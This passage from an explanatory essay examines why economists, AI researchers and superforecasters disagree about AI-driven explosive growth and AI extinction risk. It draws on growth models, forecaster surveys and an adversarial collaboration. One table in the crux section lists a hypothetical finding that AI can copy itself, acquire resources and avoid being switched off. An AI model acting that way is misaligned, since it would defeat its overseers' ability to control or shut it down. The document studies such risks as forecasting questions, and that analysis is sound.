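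Research is central to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, who review models in which growth feeds on itself. They call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% in a year. Labour prevents this today, because a company can reinvest its profits in more machines but can't manufacture more workers. If AI could do nearly everything that workers do, companies could add workers by buying computers. In the main model, output depends on productivity *A* and on a stock *K* of machines, which now includes the AI workers:

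output = *A* × *K*^*β*

Part of the output pays for research, which raises *A*. Ideas get harder to find, so a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by only *r*%, and American data suggest that *r* is about 0.32. Growth keeps accelerating if

*β* + *r* > 1

If twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, *β* is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Doubling all the inputs then eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, so there is more than twice as much to invest in the next round. When people do the work, investment can add only ordinary machines, for which *β* is about 0.3. The sum is then at most 0.62, so growth doesn't take off.

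Erdil and Besiroglu get a similar result without assuming any research, provided AI workers are cheap enough. By one estimate of how much computing a human brain does, the computers to run one AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then expand its AI workforce fast enough for explosive growth. But the brain may do ten times as much computing. One AI worker would then cost $150,000, and even an economy that invested everything it produced would only just reach the threshold for explosive growth. Chip prices halve about every two and a half years, so they would take about eight years to fall tenfold. These figures leave out the cost of robots.

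A third calculation in their review allows for tasks that AI can't do. If AI makes most tasks almost free, the remaining share *f* limits how much the economy can produce. Under a fairly cautious assumption about how well tasks can substitute for each other, output rises by a factor of 1/*f*². The table applies this formula to several shares, including Acemoglu's.

| Share of tasks that AI makes almost free | Output multiplies by |
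|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's share) | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 100 |

Even in a model that allows for explosive growth, AI that affected only Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks would raise output by at most about 10%, even if it made those tasks free. The two sides differ in how much human work they assume AI will be able to take over, including the work of finding new ideas. Acemoglu looks ten years ahead and relies on experiments with AI that already existed. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would follow if someone built AI that could replace people almost everywhere. Both could be right if productivity gains are tiny until the 2030s and enormous once such AI exists.

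Speed matters too. A hundredfold increase in output over ten years is growth of 58% a year, but over 40 years it is only 12% a year, which isn't explosive by their definition. People who expect adoption to take decades can therefore accept the hundredfold increase and still reject the forecast of explosive growth.

Governments might also slow AI down on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would give up too much money and military power. As an example, they cite England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out. They concede that governments have restricted nuclear power quite effectively, and their view depends on AI being more like nuclear weapons, which several countries have acquired despite efforts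 to stop them. They also warn that explosive growth lies far outside the conditions in which economists have tested these models.

A survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that economists disagree for similar reasons. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The economists gave a 14% chance to the scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The researchers found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

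Suppose an economist holds the typical views in the survey. She sees a 14% chance of rapid AI progress, and expects growth of 3.5% a year if it happens and 2.5% overall. If news from the AI companies persuaded her to raise the 14% to 50%, her overall forecast would rise only to about 2.9%. If she kept the 14% but came to expect 30% growth in the rapid case, it would rise to about 6.2%. Better evidence of AI's abilities would therefore do little to bring her forecast closer to that of someone who uses Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

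### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

In the 2022 tournament, months of written debate changed neither side's views on extinction. Karger and colleagues thought this would be puzzling if people reasoned as Aumann assumed, and critics suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

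The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts from the 2022 tournament. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which participants had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

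Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
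| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the worried group. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything a sceptic had told them.

The two groups understood each other. In a final survey, each could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side used. The sceptics said that killing everyone is very hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that theory is a poor substitute for evidence. The worried group said that nobody knows how to make advanced AI share human goals, and that competition pushes companies to be careless.

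One participant noticed that the sceptics estimated the risk by asking what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group asked what would have to go right for it to survive. If a catastrophe needs five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 3%. If survival needs five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of a catastrophe is 67%. Both calculations multiply the probabilities correctly, so the answer depends on which outcome a person treats as normal.

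The sceptics treated survival as normal because the world usually changes slowly and humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group's precedent was the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Each precedent is a reference class, and an argument about AI alone can't show which is right. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the project's researchers, said that people in policy debates rarely state what belief they are starting from.

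### Looking for evidence that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the best of them. The table gives each group's median answers for four of these and for one longer-range question about economic growth. The figures in a row don't combine exactly because each is a separate median.

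| Event | Chance, worried group | Risk if yes / if no | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
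| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 26% / 20% | 2% | 0.5% / 0.1% |

The question about AI copying itself was one of the best at bringing the two sides together, but it would close only about 5% of the gap. For a typical pair of opponents, who gave 22.9% and 0.2%, that is roughly one percentage point out of 23. If the answer was "no", which both thought more likely, the gap would narrow, mostly because the worried person would be reassured and lower their estimate to 19.4%. A "yes" would widen it, because the worried person's estimate would rise to 30.5% while the sceptic's would hardly move.

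A sceptic's low estimate also limits how much any such question can seem to matter to her. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of ending up at 1% already accounts for her whole 0.1%. Surprising evidence could still change her mind a great deal, but she has to consider that unlikely.

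Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each event separately, so nobody knows how much of the gap several events together would close. The answers were also less stable than they look in the table. One question asked participants to imagine that AI had killed people in two incidents, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried participants' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. When the researchers asked for about an hour's thought on a version of the same question, the median was 17%.

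The two sides also disagreed about whose opinion counts as evidence. If leading AI safety researchers became much less afraid, the worried group would too, but the typical sceptic wouldn't change her estimate at all. The most informative event for the sceptics would be superforecasters changing their minds. This is the clearest reason Aumann's theorem doesn't apply here. The theorem requires each side to treat the other's conclusion as the product of sound reasoning, and these participants did so mainly for people who already reasoned as they did.

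Rapid economic growth would be a poor test of the danger from AI, because the participants disagreed about what it would show. Ten of the 22 said that growth above 15% would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would mean that people had learned to control it. Settling economists' dispute about growth might therefore not help settle the dispute about extinction.

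The groups agreed much more about AI's abilities and about the very long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and widespread misery.

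| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. But the agreement in the bottom row may show only that both groups were unsure, because these forecasts look a thousand years ahead.

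The project's findings come from 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly, so they don't show how widely experts in general are divided. But they make it hard to blame this group's disagreement on ignorance of the other side's case. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two sides started with different priors, or initial probabilities, and then got little new evidence from reading each other's comments.

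Other adversarial collaborations also rarely end with one side adopting the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in many of those projects could run a new experiment together, but no experiment can test whether AI will cause extinction by 2100.

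### All tasks and all jobs

Experts can also appear to disagree because they answered different questions. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation decades later than they would be able to do every task.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
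| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 figures come from 352 researchers surveyed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the later ones from Grace and colleagues. Every survey found a large gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, so the gap wasn't an accident of one sample. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made more than five times as much difference. Two experts may therefore give dates decades apart only because they were asked different questions.

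The date for a 50% chance also exaggerates some changes in opinion and hides others. For all occupations, that date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But the date by which researchers gave the same event a 10% chance hardly moved, from 2036 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2023 one.

Labels such as "optimist" cause similar confusion. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration objected to being called sceptics. One said a 1% risk was high, and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

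Better questions can remove only this kind of disagreement. The participants in the adversarial collaboration all answered the same carefully defined question, and the two groups were still about 20 percentage points apart. When the researchers asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years instead of existential catastrophe, the groups' medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the medians fell from over a hundred to about thirty, but the gap in percentage points remained large.

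### Who becomes an expert

Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that people who already fear for humanity are drawn to forecasting its future. If the same is true of AI risk research, a survey of researchers in that field will show a lot of worry, even if the research never changed anyone's mind.

The clearest evidence of such selection concerns forecasts of when AI will match people. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 in a widely quoted study. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a specialised field whose members are trying to build it. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, and the people from the AGI groups gave the earliest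 dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

Surveying every author at a large conference avoids that problem, but most of them don't reply. In the 2016 survey, 21% of the researchers invited responded. If a fifth of a field responds and 40% of those respondents are worried, the worried share of the whole field could be anywhere from 8% to 88%, depending on what the others think. Neither extreme is likely, but people who care about AI's long-run effects may well be more willing to answer such a survey.

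Selection affects the superforecasters too. Short-range questions usually reward people who expect little change, so those who tend to expect dramatic events would have scored badly and dropped out.

People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to study its risks, which would skew the average opinion among researchers. The number of worried researchers is therefore not independent evidence of danger. But this selection doesn't show which researchers are wrong. Most people who study earthquakes probably thought earthquakes were important before they started, and that is no reason to doubt their forecasts.

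### Who gains from a forecast

Many of the best-known forecasters also have something to gain. Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's warning, runs a company that sells AI chips. Dario Amodei's company sells AI models, and a forecast that AI will soon do most office work may impress investors and customers. Researchers who warn of extinction can attract readers, donations and influence, and sceptics can build a following by mocking them.

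These motives can conflict. The head of an AI company may want people to believe that AI is powerful, which makes it sound valuable, and also that it is safe, which keeps regulators away. Amodei has warned of both mass unemployment and catastrophe. A cynic can explain these warnings as advertising, but could have explained a reassuring forecast as salesmanship too. Because an explanation like this fits any forecast, it doesn't help us judge whether the forecast is true.

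There is little direct evidence about how much incentives change forecasts, but the adversarial collaboration offers some. Rosenberg and colleagues paid participants by the hour and published their comments under false names, so taking part could not bring anyone publicity or sales. The two groups still remained far apart, which suggests that those incentives can't explain most of the gap. Social pressure may still have contributed, since many participants had colleagues and friends who shared their views, and changing sides could have been awkward.

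A forecast is weaker evidence when the forecaster has a motive for making it, but that doesn't make it evidence for the opposite view. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. The table shows how her estimate should change after she hears from three speakers. The probabilities are invented.

| What she hears | Chance of hearing it if the system is dangerous | Chance if it is safe | Her new estimate of danger |
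|---|---|---|---|
| An independent tester says it is safe | 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| The seller says it is safe | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| The seller says it is dangerous | 20% | 5% | 31% |

The seller's reassurance lowers her estimate only slightly, because he would probably have given it even if the system were dangerous. If he always called his products safe, her estimate would stay at 10%. She would be wrong to conclude from his motive that the system is dangerous. A warning from him would count for much more than his reassurance, provided he had nothing to gain from it, and it is uncertain whether that is true of AI companies.

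Motives also matter less when forecasters show how they reached their forecast. Anyone can check Acemoglu's multiplication, or replace his 4.6% with another number and see how the result changes, without knowing who pays him. Hinton's 10% to 20% has no such steps to check, and neither does Huang's confidence that the danger is small. The public has only their judgment to rely on, so it is reasonable to ask what might have influenced it.
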